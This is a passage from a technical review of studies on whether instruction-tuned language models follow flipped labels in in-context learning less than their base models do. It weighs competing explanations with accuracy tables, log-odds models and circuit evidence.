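His main measure, the "semantic override rate", can't be used for the comparison because its definition makes it zero on two-label tasks and on his tasks with three or four labels, where he shifted every label to the next one. This is why he reports a rate of exactly zero for all 320 combinations of model, task and random seed. In his abstract, he describes the measure as correctness under the flipped meanings, but his separate "prompt alignment" score measures that, and it was well above zero.

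The accuracy figures in the appendix are more useful. The table below shows accuracy against the true labels on the five two-label tasks with eight demonstrations. The last column uses the formula from the PaLM section to estimate how often each model followed the flipped labels.

| Dataset | Normal labels: base / Instruct | Flipped labels: base / Instruct | Estimated share following: base / Instruct |
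|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.9 / 92.5 | 37.4 / 47.4 | 65% / 53% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.2 / 93.7 | 41.1 / 48.4 | 61% / 52% |
| ETHOS | 75.2 / 66.8 | 34.6 / 53.7 | 81% / 39% |
| QQP | 77.3 / 78.4 | 60.1 / 71.6 | 32% / 12% |
| MRPC | 71.1 / 64.6 | 54.4 / 44.7 | 40% / 68% |

The Instruct model followed the flipped labels less on four of the five tasks. The difference is modest for sentiment and large for hate speech, as it was for Falcon-40B. On MRPC the Instruct model again followed them more, but this result is also hard to interpret. One correctly labelled demonstration cut the model's accuracy from 69% to 47%, and one flipped demonstration cut it by almost the same amount, so the model was evidently reacting to something other than the label mapping.

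Results on the three tasks with more labels are mixed. Flipping the labels lowered the Instruct model's accuracy less than the base model's on AG News (42 points against 50), but more on the two entailment tasks, MNLI (19 against 14) and SNLI (21 against 16). Krishna Kumar gives no error bars for these few-shot scores, so the smaller differences may be noise. Overall, the results on five of the eight tasks agree with the Flan-PaLM result.

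The ETHOS results show why the cause is hard to identify from such figures. Without demonstrations, the base model scored 41% and the Instruct model 66%, so tuning seems to have strengthened the model's prior knowledge of what the labels "HATE" and "NOT_HATE" mean. With eight normal demonstrations, the base model scored 75% and the Instruct model 67%. The Instruct model thus began with a stronger prior and learned less from the demonstrations, and either difference would make it follow flipped labels less.

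Each prompt in this experiment began with an instruction, such as to classify the sentiment of a review as POS or NEG, and the flipped demonstrations then contradicted it. This may matter for tuned models in particular, because a model trained to obey instructions may follow this one rather than the demonstrations, even if the label words influence it no more than before tuning. The PaLM and Falcon prompts had no instruction in the main comparisons, so this concern doesn't apply there.

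Krishna Kumar describes the models' answers under flipped labels as incoherent, which fits the AG News results better than the SST-2 results. On AG News, the Instruct model gave the true label 44% of the time, the demonstrated label 21%, and neither 35%. With normal labels, only 14% of its answers were wrong. On SST-2, the base model followed the flipped labels on about two-thirds of queries. Its accuracy against the true labels fell from 66% with four flipped demonstrations to 37% with eight, so it seems to have been partway through learning the mapping.

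### Tuned models without a base counterpart

Five of the other models in the same study are instruction-tuned, but Krishna Kumar did not test their base versions. With eight demonstrations on SST-2, these five followed flipped labels at estimated rates from 11% (Gemma-3-4B) to 43% (Llama-3.2-3B). The study's two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, reached 65% and 48%. As in the matched pairs, the instruction-tuned models followed flipped labels less often than the base models, but these models also differ in developer, size and pretraining data.

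The choice of task matters at least as much, so a claim that a tuned model resists flipped labels means little without the name of the task. Gemma-3-1B, a tuned model and the smallest of the eight, followed flipped labels on about a quarter of SST-2 queries but about 80% of ETHOS queries. Its accuracy on ETHOS without demonstrations was 30%, worse than guessing, so it had little useful prior knowledge to override.

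Eight demonstrations may also be too few to show what a model can do. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a language model learned to apply flipped labels to financial news, but needed substantially more demonstrations than to take on a persona. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did badly when "Yes" and "No" were swapped in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Fine-tuning on the flipped task worked much better. Neither result compares a base model with its instruction-tuned or chat version, so they show that flipped labels are difficult, but not that such training makes them more difficult.

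A prompt can overcome a word's meaning much more easily when every demonstration carries the same contrary label. In Liu's experiments, Qwen3-8B still answered 42% of queries correctly when seven of the eight demonstrations carried the misleading label. When all eight did, accuracy fell to zero. A model can copy a label that never varies without reading the demonstrations, but to follow flipped labels it must work out which texts go with which word. So the difficulty with flipped labels can't be a general unwillingness to use a word against its meaning.

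### State-space and hybrid models

All the models so far are transformers, which use attention to access any earlier token in the prompt. A state-space model processes the text in order and updates a running summary of fixed size. Hybrid models combine the two. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested two state-space models, two hybrids and three transformers, all with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used sixteen text-understanding datasets, with 4 to 32 demonstrations, and flipped the labels in both the demonstrations and the test questions.

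All seven models scored higher with flipped demonstrations than with none, and the models with attention improved the most as the number of demonstrations grew. Wang and his co-authors conclude that every architecture can learn a mapping that contradicts the model's prior knowledge. Because these models are so small, the result is further evidence against the claim that small models do not respond to flipped labels.

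The results are weaker evidence that the models *override* the usual meanings of the labels, because each result is a gain over a prompt with no demonstrations. If that baseline uses the flipped labels too, a model that classifies 70% of texts correctly by meaning starts at 30%. A gain of 15 points would take it to 45%, which is still below chance on a two-label task. A low baseline may also explain why Mamba2 and Zamba2 gained almost nothing from normal demonstrations but did gain from flipped ones. With normal labels they could already answer by meaning, so the demonstrations had less to add.

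Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can follow flipped labels without being very large or a pure transformer. This makes it harder to attribute a tuned model's failure to follow them to size or architecture alone. The experiment used only pretrained models, so it can't show the effect of tuning.

### Tests that are still missing

The most useful missing experiment would run a flipped-label test on one model after each stage of its training. Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version are only the first and last stages, so a difference between them could come from supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or both. Suitable models already exist, such as the thirteen versions of Olmo 3 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which measures how varied their outputs are, not how they treat labels. No flipped-label test appears to have been published on these versions,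 or on a matched series of base, SFT, DPO and RL models from the Llama, Qwen or Gemma families.

The six versions that had reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning would be especially useful for testing whether practice at using "positive" for praise causes the resistance. If it does, these models should follow flipped labels about as readily as the base model. If they resist as much as the instruct model does, that would be evidence against this explanation.

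There also appears to be no published flipped-label test on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model could write that the labels are reversed and then apply the reversed rule, or write that the labels are mistakes and correct them. Standard label probabilities would not capture this reasoning, because it comes before the label.

The nearest evidence comes from images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and Gemma4-31B on questions about the colors and numbers of objects in pictures that contradict ordinary knowledge. In the counting task, the models gave many correct answers almost no probability before seeing any demonstrations, and sixteen demonstrations raised it substantially. Tuned models of this size can thus learn from a prompt to set aside an expectation. But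 the demonstrations taught them to report what the picture shows in words that kept their usual meaning, whereas flipped labels require a model to perceive the input correctly and then describe it with the wrong word.

No flipped-label results seem to be available for the leading commercial models of 2026. Anyone with access to such a model could measure whether it follows flipped labels. To find out whether tuning made it less willing to do so, they would also need its base version, which developers of closed models generally do not release.

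## Three explanations and how to tell them apart

In most of the matched comparisons, the tuned model followed flipped labels less than its base model did. At least three changes could produce that result.

One explanation is that tuning makes the model give more weight to how well a label word's meaning fits the text. The model still learns the swapped mapping from the demonstrations as well as it did before, but its tendency to call praise "positive" outweighs that mapping. Wei and colleagues suggested that tuning might give the model more semantic priors or make it rely more on those it already has, and both possibilities fit this explanation.

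Another explanation is that the tuned model assumes normal use. It assigns a lower probability to the prompt's author having swapped the labels on purpose, so it treats flipped demonstrations as mistakes or noise. A human annotator who found "positive" beside every hostile review might also suspect an error in the file and keep labelling normally. "Assumes" here describes the model's probabilities and doesn't require anything like a conscious belief.

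The remaining explanation, weaker learning, is that the tuned model learns less from each demonstration about which texts go with which label, whatever the labels are.

### A simple model of the switch

The log-odds of the flipped answer are its margin over the ordinary answer. In the simplest model, they are

*n* × *e* − *p*,

where *n* is the number of flipped demonstrations, *e* is the evidence that each one adds, and *p* is the prior in favour of the ordinary answer, with *e* and *p* in nats. The model gives the flipped answer once the total is above zero, so it switches at *n* = *p*/*e*. This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, with the added assumption that every demonstration contributes the same amount.

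Suppose a base model has a prior of 4 nats and gains 0.25 nats of evidence from each demonstration, so it switches at the 16th. Tuning then either doubles the prior or halves the evidence from each demonstration.

| Flipped demonstrations | Before tuning | Prior doubled | Evidence halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| 8 | −2 | −6 | −3 |
| 16 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| 32 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | +8 | +4 | +2 |

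Both changes move the switch to 32 demonstrations, so a test at that point can't show which one occurred. A single measurement at another number of demonstrations can't either, because a tuned model at −2 nats with 16 demonstrations could have half the evidence or a prior of 6 nats.

Even when researchers measure accuracy at every number of demonstrations, it can fail to distinguish stronger priors from weaker evidence. Each query switches when *n* passes *p*/*e*, where the prior *p* varies between queries. Doubling every prior or halving the evidence doubles this ratio, so both changes produce the same accuracy curve. The log-odds differ, however, because a larger prior lowers their starting point, while weaker evidence makes them rise less steeply with *n*.

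But stronger label meanings and an assumption that the labels are used normally would both raise the prior *p*, so even a complete log-odds curve can't distinguish these two explanations. Telling them apart requires changing the prompt or the model.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* tests a closely related equation with an added term for activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the model's internal activations. In the equation, steering shifts the prior but does not change the evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on flipped financial-news labels, the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour.

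However, a good fit doesn't show that a model has a separate prior and rate of learning. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a law with separate parameters for the prior and for how efficiently a model uses each demonstration. They concluded that tuning Llama-3.1-8B had lowered the prior probability of the behaviours it was meant to suppress, but had not reduced the model's ability to learn them from demonstrations. Yet formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted their data about equally well.

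For two competing mappings, their law also splits *e* into two factors, *K* × log(*P*⁺/*P*⁻), where *K* is the efficiency and *P*⁺ and *P*⁻ are the probabilities that the demonstrated mapping and its rival give to a demonstration. Weaker learning could therefore mean that the model makes less use of each demonstration or that it distinguishes the two mappings less clearly.

In some mathematical models, a firmer prior and weaker learning are the same thing. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, represent the prior as a number of imaginary earlier examples. In their illustration, the old label starts with a probability of 97%, about 30 times that of the new one. If the prior counts as 0.31 examples, three examples of the new label reduce the old label's probability to 9%. If it counts as 3.1 examples, the same three reduce it only to 49%.

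A prior worth ten times as many examples has exactly the same effect as counting each new example as a tenth of one, so no curve for that kind of prompt could distinguish the two. The numbers are made up, and the calculation ignores the texts beside the labels, so it is closer to Liu's prompts with one uniform label than to a real flip. But it shows that a model's preference without demonstrations may not reveal how hard that preference is to change.

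### Splitting the margin in two

Gao and Gao's split of the margin needs only two versions of the same prompt. Let *N* be the margin for the true label when the demonstrations are normal, and *F* the margin for the flipped label when they are flipped. Gao and Gao then define

*R* = (*N* + *F*)/2 and *P* = (*N* − *F*)/2.

*R* is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations. *P* is the part that follows the meaning of the label words, so it helps the correct answer in the normal prompt and hurts it in the flipped one. Since *F* = *R* − *P*, the model follows the flipped labels when *R* is larger than *P*. In the simple model, *R* corresponds to *n* × *e* and *P* to the prior.

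Suppose *N* is 5 nats and *F* is −1, so *R* is 2 and *P* is 3. If tuning doubles both *R* and *P*, *N* becomes 10 and *F* becomes −2. The model makes the same choices with more confidence. On the flipped prompt, the probability of the flipped label falls from 27% to 12%, and its log-probability falls from −1.3 to −2.1.

A researcher who measured log-probability would report that the tuned model resists flipped labels more, while one who counted answers would report no change. Multiplying both parts by the same factor is equivalent to lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are. Gao and Gao found roughly this scaling when they compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B. Researchers can check whether the *balance* has changed by comparing *P*/*R*, which is 1.5 before and after tuning in this example.

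The rate at which the model follows flipped labels can also change a lot when their log-probability changes little. If *F* rises from −0.1 to +0.1 on every query, the model goes from never following the flipped labels to always following them, but their log-probability rises by only 0.1 nats.

The names of the two parts can mislead, because the split assumes that demonstrations count equally in both prompts. Suppose the label's meaning contributes 2 nats and the demonstrations contribute 4, so that *R* is 4 and *P* is 2. If tuning then makes the model discount flipped demonstrations as mistakes, they might contribute only 1 nat, while normal ones still contribute 4. *N* stays at 6, but *F* falls from 2 to −1. This lowers *R* to 2.5 and raises *P* to 3.5, even though the label's meaning still contributes 2 nats.

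*P* has risen by 1.5 nats even though the words' meanings have no stronger effect than before, so a rise in *P* alone doesn't show that the effect of label meanings has strengthened. The change in *R* helps tell the explanations apart, because discounting lowers *R* by as much as it raises *P*. If both *P* and *R* rise after tuning, discounting can't be the only change.

### What each explanation predicts

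The table gives the predictions for a tuned model compared with its base model, if only one explanation is true.

| Test | Stronger label meanings | Assumed normal use | Weaker learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels | No loss | No loss | Lower accuracy, or more demonstrations needed |
| More flipped demonstrations | Log-odds start lower and rise at the same rate | Resistance until mistakes become an implausible explanation, then a switch | Log-odds start at the same point and rise more slowly |
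| A notice that the labels are swapped | Limited help, because the words' meanings still pull | Most of the extra resistance disappears | Helps, by supplying the mapping in words |
| A question asking for the mapping | States the swapped mapping, but still labels by meaning | Notices the mismatch and calls it an error, or gives the normal mapping | Often can't state the mapping |
| Brief retraining on swapped labels in other tasks | Little benefit for label words not used in the retraining | Quick benefit, including for new label words | Slower benefit, which extends to arbitrary labels |

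Arbitrary labels are the best test of weaker learning, because neither of the other explanations applies to them. But a good score isn't conclusive, since a model that reads the texts better can score well despite some loss of learning. Gao and Gao also found that with word labels, models use attention heads that barely matter when the labels are symbols, so a test with symbols would miss any damage to those heads.

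The predicted effect of adding demonstrations depends on what the model treats as the alternative to a deliberate swap. In another invented example, careful authors mislabel 5% of texts, whether they use the labels normally or swap them, while careless authors label at random. Each flipped demonstration favours a deliberate swap over careful normal use by 2.9 nats, but over careless labelling by only 0.64 nats. If the swap starts 4 nats behind each alternative, it becomes more likely than careful normal use after two flipped demonstrations and more likely than careless labelling after seven.

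Until then, the model has reason to ignore the demonstrations and rely on the label's meaning, which would look like slow learning. A model that readily treats strange labels as careless errors could therefore be confused with one that has become worse at learning from demonstrations, but testing with arbitrary labels would distinguish the two.

A notice that the labels are swapped should remove any doubt about what the prompt's author intended. If the notice makes the tuned model as willing as the base model to follow flipped labels, stronger label meanings become a less likely explanation. Weaker learning would still be possible, because a model that can't extract the mapping from examples may follow it as an instruction, so researchers also need to test arbitrary labels such as foo and bar. If the tuned model learns those as well as the base model does, and the notice removes its extra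 resistance to flipped labels, assumed normal use is the best explanation of the three.

Asking the model what the label "positive" means in the examples is less reliable, because the model may be unable to describe the mapping it applies, or may describe a different one. The question also draws the model's attention to the labels, and the answer could become a hint for the classification, so researchers should ask it in a separate run.

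Retraining can help distinguish the explanations only if the test uses different tasks and label words from the training. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* reports its best results with swapped "Yes" and "No" after fine-tuning the model on prompts that contained demonstrations. But the researchers trained the model on the same swapped task, which can store the new mapping in the weights, so all three explanations predict an improvement.

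Differences between tasks can also help tell the explanations apart. If stronger label meanings cause the resistance, it should be greatest on tasks where the model already has a firm preference without demonstrations. If the cause is an assumption about what prompt authors intend, resistance should vary less between tasks. SUBJ would be useful to examine because Wei and colleagues saw the least resistance there. The model may have only a weak preference for the usual labels on that dataset, but unusually informative demonstrations would also explain the result.

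### Where the simple model breaks down

Later demonstrations add less than earlier ones in practice, and *Belief Dynamics* accounts for this by replacing *n* with *n*^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5 and a coefficient of 1 nat, 16 demonstrations still provide 4 nats, as in the first example. But doubling the prior or halving the coefficient now moves the switch to 64 demonstrations instead of 32. The two changes are still indistinguishable at the switch, and a modest change in the prior or the coefficient can look like a large loss of willingness to follow flipped labels.

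Gao and Gao describe one possible cause of these diminishing returns. The attention heads that look up labels give a roughly fixed total of attention to the demonstrations whose class matches the query, so additional matches split the same total. Kossen and colleagues observed a plateau, which suggests that the evidence levels off completely. If it does, a larger prior could prevent the switch.

A model can also make too little use of the first few demonstrations. In Qwen3-4B, the same attention heads mostly attend to the start of the prompt until some label has appeared twice. When no label repeated, Qwen3-4B answered with a label on only 10% of prompts, compared with 67% for Llama-3.2-3B. Something similar might explain why Flan-PaLM failed with one demonstration per class, although nobody appears to have checked its internals for this.

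The order of the demonstrations also matters, which a simple sum doesn't allow for. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normal and flipped demonstrations in three orders: normal first, flipped first, or alternating. Predictions differed significantly between orders on almost every task, and the models favoured whichever mapping was closer to the query.

The explanations can all be true at once. If tuning raises the prior from 4 nats to 5 and lowers the evidence per demonstration from 0.25 nats to 0.2, the model switches after 25 demonstrations instead of 16. Either change alone would move the switch to 20.

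They can also affect each other. A stronger link between "positive" and praise might make one flipped demonstration look more like a mistake, but it also makes a long run of such mistakes harder to believe. In the example of the careful author, cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% raises the evidence for a swap over normal use from 2.9 to 4.6 nats per demonstration. So stronger label meanings could make a model switch after fewer demonstrations, if they act through its expectations about the prompt rather than by directly biasing its answer.

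## First explanation: label meanings pull harder after tuning

The usual argument that tuning strengthens the pull of label meanings starts from the training data. A typical training prompt might contain an instruction to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, a few labelled reviews, and then a new one to label. Wei, Hou and colleagues call the task in such a prompt "redundantly defined", because the instruction and the label words both identify it.

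Under this explanation, the model has little need of the demonstrations because it can work out the task without them. Training strengthens whatever produces correct answers, which in these prompts is mainly the use of word meaning. The model then continues to rely more on word meaning when a later prompt attaches the labels to the wrong texts.

### Testing the argument from training data

Label words help Flan-PaLM identify the task much more than instructions do. Wei, Hou and colleagues tested the model on eleven unfamiliar tasks, with and without instructions, using either ordinary label words or arbitrary symbols. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

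| Model | Instruction and label words | Label words only | Instruction only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9 | 61.6 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3 | 70.0 | 57.0 | 50.5 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 58.1 |

Leaving out the instruction lowered scores by 2 to 5 points. Replacing the label words lowered them by 11 to 22 points, even though the instruction still described the task. Without the label words, the smallest model did no better than guessing, even with both an instruction and demonstrations. The results cover only tuned models, so they don't show that tuning caused this dependence on label words. They do support the premise that label words alone can make demonstrations nearly redundant.

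The next premise, that the model has little need for demonstrations in training, is only partly true of Flan, because some of its training prompts contained them. Wei, Bosma and colleagues trained and tested one version of the 2021 model with up to 16 demonstrations per prompt. The demonstrations helped most on tasks with long or varied answers, such as translation, possibly because they showed the model what form the answer should take. In a two-label task, the model has less to learn about the form of the answer.

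Longpre and colleagues found that including demonstrations in as few as 5% of the training prompts could greatly improve performance on test prompts without demonstrations. Those test prompts had no examples from which the model could learn a mapping from inputs to labels, so some of the benefit must have come from something else, such as a better grasp of the tasks. The usefulness of demonstrations in training is therefore not evidence that the model is learning to follow their labels.

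The weakest step is the claim that training on redundant prompts favours meaning. Suppose the demonstrations contribute *R* nats to the correct label's margin and its meaning contributes *P*. With two possible labels, the training loss is

log(1 + e^−(*R* + *P*)).

An extra nat from either source lowers the loss by the same amount, because the loss depends only on their sum. Redundancy alone therefore doesn't push a model towards relying on meaning, but the loss doesn't penalise a model that does.

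Prompts without demonstrations do favour meaning, because *R* is zero and only a larger *P* can lower the loss. Suppose *R* is 2.87 and *P* is 2.52, the values Gao and Gao measured in a base model. The slope of the loss is then about 0.005 per nat in a prompt with demonstrations and 0.075 in one without. The prompt without demonstrations therefore pushes *P* up about 16 times as hard, and doesn't push *R* at all. This assumes that meaning contributes equally in both prompts and that the model can increase *R* and *P* equally easily. If *P* is easier to increase, even prompts with demonstrations could shift the balance towards meaning. That might be why randomized labels hardly affected MetaICL, despite its training on demonstrations.

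The argument's last step depends on how the model generalises. Ordinary instruction data rarely sets a label's meaning against the demonstrations, so training doesn't directly teach the model which to follow when they conflict. Research on conflicts between a prompt and the facts a model has stored gives some evidence about what happens.

### How tuning changes reliance on a prompt's facts

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models throughout instruction tuning, using prompts that contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. They tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two passes through the data.

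Their tests included altered biographies of 500 real people and 400 questions about passages describing fictional world events. In another test, the model had to give a famous saying an unusual ending, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" for "Absence makes the heart grow". The researchers counted how often the output contained the answer that matched the prompt.

Reliance on the prompt rose and then fell during tuning. For Llama2-7B tuned on TULU, the score on fictional events went from 40% to almost 90% before gradually declining. The model's average across the tests went from about 30% to 60%, then back to about 35%. Its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving, including on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer appears in the passage. The pattern appeared across the three model families and three datasets. Telling the model to prioritize the prompt over what it already knew did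 not prevent the decline.

Goyal and colleagues then removed different kinds of examples from the training data, mostly using Llama2-7B and Alpaca:

- They removed the 5% of examples that named countries or capitals, then tested the model on prompts with false capitals. Reliance on the prompt still fell, so the model had not simply memorised the tested facts during tuning.
- They kept only the examples with an input passage or other context, about 30% of the data. Reliance still fell, so the cause was not just the many questions that had no context to use.
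- They removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context. Reliance then hardly fell.

The last result suggests that models learn to rely less on context from examples that don't require it, such as a question about which country Lionel Messi plays for, paired with an account of his career. Removing these examples also lowered the model's benchmark scores, so the model may have kept its reliance on context partly because it learned less overall. But the researchers found the same effect when they trained on SQuAD and removed the quarter of its examples with the most predictable answers.

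They explain the rise and fall with a mathematical analysis of a one-layer transformer. Early in tuning, the model makes its largest errors on examples it can't answer without the context, so these examples dominate the updates and shift its attention towards the context. As those errors shrink, examples it can also answer from memory dominate instead. If memory predicts their answers better than the context does, further training shifts attention back towards the subject of the question, which triggers the stored answer.

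In the same analysis, adding pure recall questions strengthens the push towards the subject and leaves the push towards the context unchanged. This matches the effect of prompts without demonstrations in the calculation above. But both influences can grow together in the calculation with *R* and *P*, while in the one-layer model attention to the context competes with attention to the subject, because attention weights must add up to one.

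In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) report that supervised fine-tuning can make models worse at using information in the prompt that doesn't contradict what they know. In the 2024 version, they found few examples that depended on context in any of three instruction datasets, which supports their hypothesis that tuning teaches a model to give less weight to the user's text. This loss could also make a model worse at learning from demonstrations, so it isn't specific evidence that word meanings pull harder.

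The composition of the data can also have the opposite effect. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports that models trained on examples with context relied more on the information provided and less on stored knowledge. This is consistent with the decline that Goyal and colleagues saw on context-only data, because a model trained with context can end up relying on it more than a model trained without it, but less than it did earlier in its own training.

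### What carries over from facts to labels

Demonstrations with normal labels resemble the Messi example, since the model can often predict the label without them. In Krishna Kumar's tests, eight demonstrations raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on film reviews by only about two points. Flan's prompts with demonstrations could therefore have contributed to a shift towards label meanings, even though they gave the model practice at reading demonstrations.

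The comparison is limited because in most of the fact tests, the model has to find an answer that is already in the prompt. With flipped labels, it must infer a rule from several examples and apply it to a new text. The altered sayings are closer to flipped labels in that the model must produce a word that goes against a strong expectation, but an instruction tells it which word to use.

The more serious problem is that the two studies use different points of comparison. Goyal and colleagues found a decline from a peak during tuning, whereas Wei and colleagues found that tuned models followed flipped labels less than their base models did. In the Goyal study, Llama2-7B ended tuning at about 35% on the fact tests, slightly above where it had started. Some of the early rise may come from learning the question format, since the researchers used each dataset's instruction template from the start.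 The fact experiment therefore shows how training can shift a model towards stored knowledge, but we can't conclude from it that the finished model will follow its prompt less than the base model does.

Testing a model on flipped labels at several points during instruction tuning would show whether the influence of label meanings follows the same course. If it does, of two models tuned on the same data for different lengths of time, one could follow flipped labels more often than their shared base model and the other less often.

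Training that fixes the problem for one kind of conflict may not fix it for another. When Goyal and colleagues enlarged the Alpaca dataset by 10% with altered facts, the model trained on it relied more on the altered biographies but did no better on the sayings, and its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. So training on false facts may not make a model more willing to follow flipped labels.

### How the model looks up a label

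The circuit study by Gao and Gao measures more directly how strongly demonstrations and label meanings influence the model's answer. Their prompts listed short sentences, one per line, each followed by an arrow and a label, and ended with a query sentence and an arrow.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token and updates it at each layer. Attention heads copy information from one token's activation to another's. In the middle layers, about twenty heads copy the class of each demonstration's sentence to the label that follows it. If "foo" follows a sentence about animals, the activation at "foo" then represents both the label and the class "animals".

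In the upper layers, about ninety "reader" heads at the final arrow compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the matching labels. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the score of the most recent label. This corrects for the readers' tendency to favour later demonstrations.

To test this account, Gao and Gao changed one part of the prompt or network at a time. When they replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence from the other class, the margin for the correct label in the base version of Qwen3-4B fell by almost 3 nats. Using a different sentence from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. No single reader was essential, but disabling twenty together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats. Disabling twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

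They then used labels with meanings in four tasks: telling animals from food, English from Spanish, questions from statements, and good from bad implied sentiment. They presented each set of twelve demonstrations with the ordinary label words, with those words swapped, and with two kinds of arbitrary labels. They calculated *R* and *P* from the ordinary and swapped versions.

Gao and Gao conclude that word meaning affects the answer through the late layers, outside the lookup circuit, but some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. When they disabled most of the model's MLPs, the components that process each token's activation separately, the margin fell by 3.8 nats with ordinary labels but only 1.1 with symbols. If both figures are for Qwen3-4B, however, the original margins were 5.4 and 1.6 nats, so the model lost about 70% of its margin in each case. General damage to the model would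 have the same effect, so this result doesn't show that these MLPs carry word meaning in particular.

The evidence about what restrains word meaning is more direct. Gao and Gao disabled the heads in the upper half of base Qwen3-4B one at a time. *P* rose for 54 of them, which they call the brakes on word meaning, and the increases add up to 3.6 nats. Disabling all 54 together might raise *P* by a different amount.

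### Demonstrations pull harder when the labels are words

Wei and colleagues interpreted their PaLM results using a subtraction that assumes demonstrations pull equally hard whether the labels are words or symbols. Gao and Gao's results for base models of four sizes suggest that they don't. All the figures below except the ratio are in nats.

| Qwen3 base model | Margin with symbols | *R* with words | *P* with words | *P*/*R* | Margin for the flipped label |
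|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.32 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 0.87 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 4B | 1.62 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 8B | 2.43 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 | 1.05 |

With symbols, the whole margin should come from the demonstrations. Yet at every size it was 0.75 to 1.47 nats smaller than *R* with word labels. One reason may be that more heads help to copy familiar words than help to copy symbols. So we can't use a gain with "foo" and "bar" to work out how much tuning strengthened the demonstrations' pull in a flipped prompt, or how much the pull of meaning must have grown.

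The same table shows why a larger *P* needn't make a model less willing to follow flipped labels. Word meaning pulled more than twice as hard in the 8B model as in the 0.6B model, but *R* grew faster, so the larger model favored the flipped label by a wider margin.

Gao and Gao single out the brakes on word meaning as the quantity that rose along with this lead. The brakes' total effect rose at every size, from 1.7 to 4.0 nats, but so did *R* and the readers' total effect. Four models of increasing size can't show which of these changes caused the improvement.

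### Qwen3-4B before and after tuning

Before testing the instruct version of Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao predicted that *P* would rise and *R* would stay the same, as we would expect if tuning made label meanings pull harder and changed nothing else. Instead, both rose by a similar factor.

| | Base | Instruct | Instruct ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*, from the demonstrations | 2.87 | 7.30 | 2.54 |
| *P*, from word meaning | 2.52 | 6.75 | 2.68 |
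| *P*/*R* | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| Margin with ordinary labels, *R* + *P* | 5.39 | 14.05 | 2.61 |
| Margin for the flipped label, *R* − *P* | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.57 |

In absolute terms, label meanings clearly pulled harder after tuning. *P* rose by more than 4 nats, to 6.75 in the instruct model, and the 95% interval for that value (5.92 to 7.55) is narrow compared with the rise. But the demonstrations also pulled harder, so the ratio between the two hardly changed. Had it stayed exactly the same, *P* would have reached 6.41 nats, which is well within the interval. The extra 0.34 nats is the only sign of a shift towards meaning.

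The flipped label's lead even grew slightly, from 0.35 to 0.55 nats. On a prompt with the average margin, its probability would rise from about 59% to 63%, counting only the flipped and ordinary labels. This is consistent with the small rise in *P*/*R*. Multiplying both parts by 2.54 would have increased the lead to 0.89 nats, but the relative shift towards meaning reduced it to 0.55.

The change in the flipped label's lead could easily be due to chance. If the errors in *R* and *P* are independent, the 95% interval for the instruct model's lead is roughly −0.6 to 1.7 nats. The true interval could be narrower or wider, because both values come from the same 96 pairs of prompts. The average margin also doesn't show how often the model chose the flipped label, since a few prompts with large margins can outweigh many with small ones.

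Gao and Gao also conclude that tuning strengthened the brakes. Disabling a group of other heads in layers 16 to 27 raised *P* by 4.9 nats in the instruct model and by about 2 in the base model, again a ratio of about two and a half. Relative to *P*, the braking was about as strong as before tuning, so this isn't evidence that tuning changed the brakes more than the rest of the model.

The increase may be specific to labels that are ordinary words, although a uniform increase in confidence would also explain all these numbers. On a separate set of prompts, Gao and Gao removed the contribution of every attention head at the final arrow. This lowered the margin by 0.69 nats in the base model and 0.60 in the instruct model when the labels were symbols, and by 0.95 and 1.00 when they were invented words. If tuning had multiplied every margin by about 2.5, the instruct model's margin should have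 fallen much more. The difference between the two sets of prompts could also explain why it didn't.

### How this fits with Flan-PaLM

Gao and Gao see their instruct result as consistent with Flan-PaLM, because word meaning had about as much influence as the demonstrations in both tuned models. But this was already true of the base version of Qwen3-4B. Wei and colleagues found that tuning changed which labels PaLM chose, while Gao and Gao found that it caused almost no change in the balance between word meaning and demonstrations, which determines this choice.

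If *R* and *P* rose by the same factor, every answer would stay the same. Such a rise could explain some of the extra loss in log-likelihood in the Falcon Instruct models, but not the changes in accuracy in Flan-PaLM, Falcon and Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger label meanings can explain those changes only if *P* grew by a larger factor than *R*.

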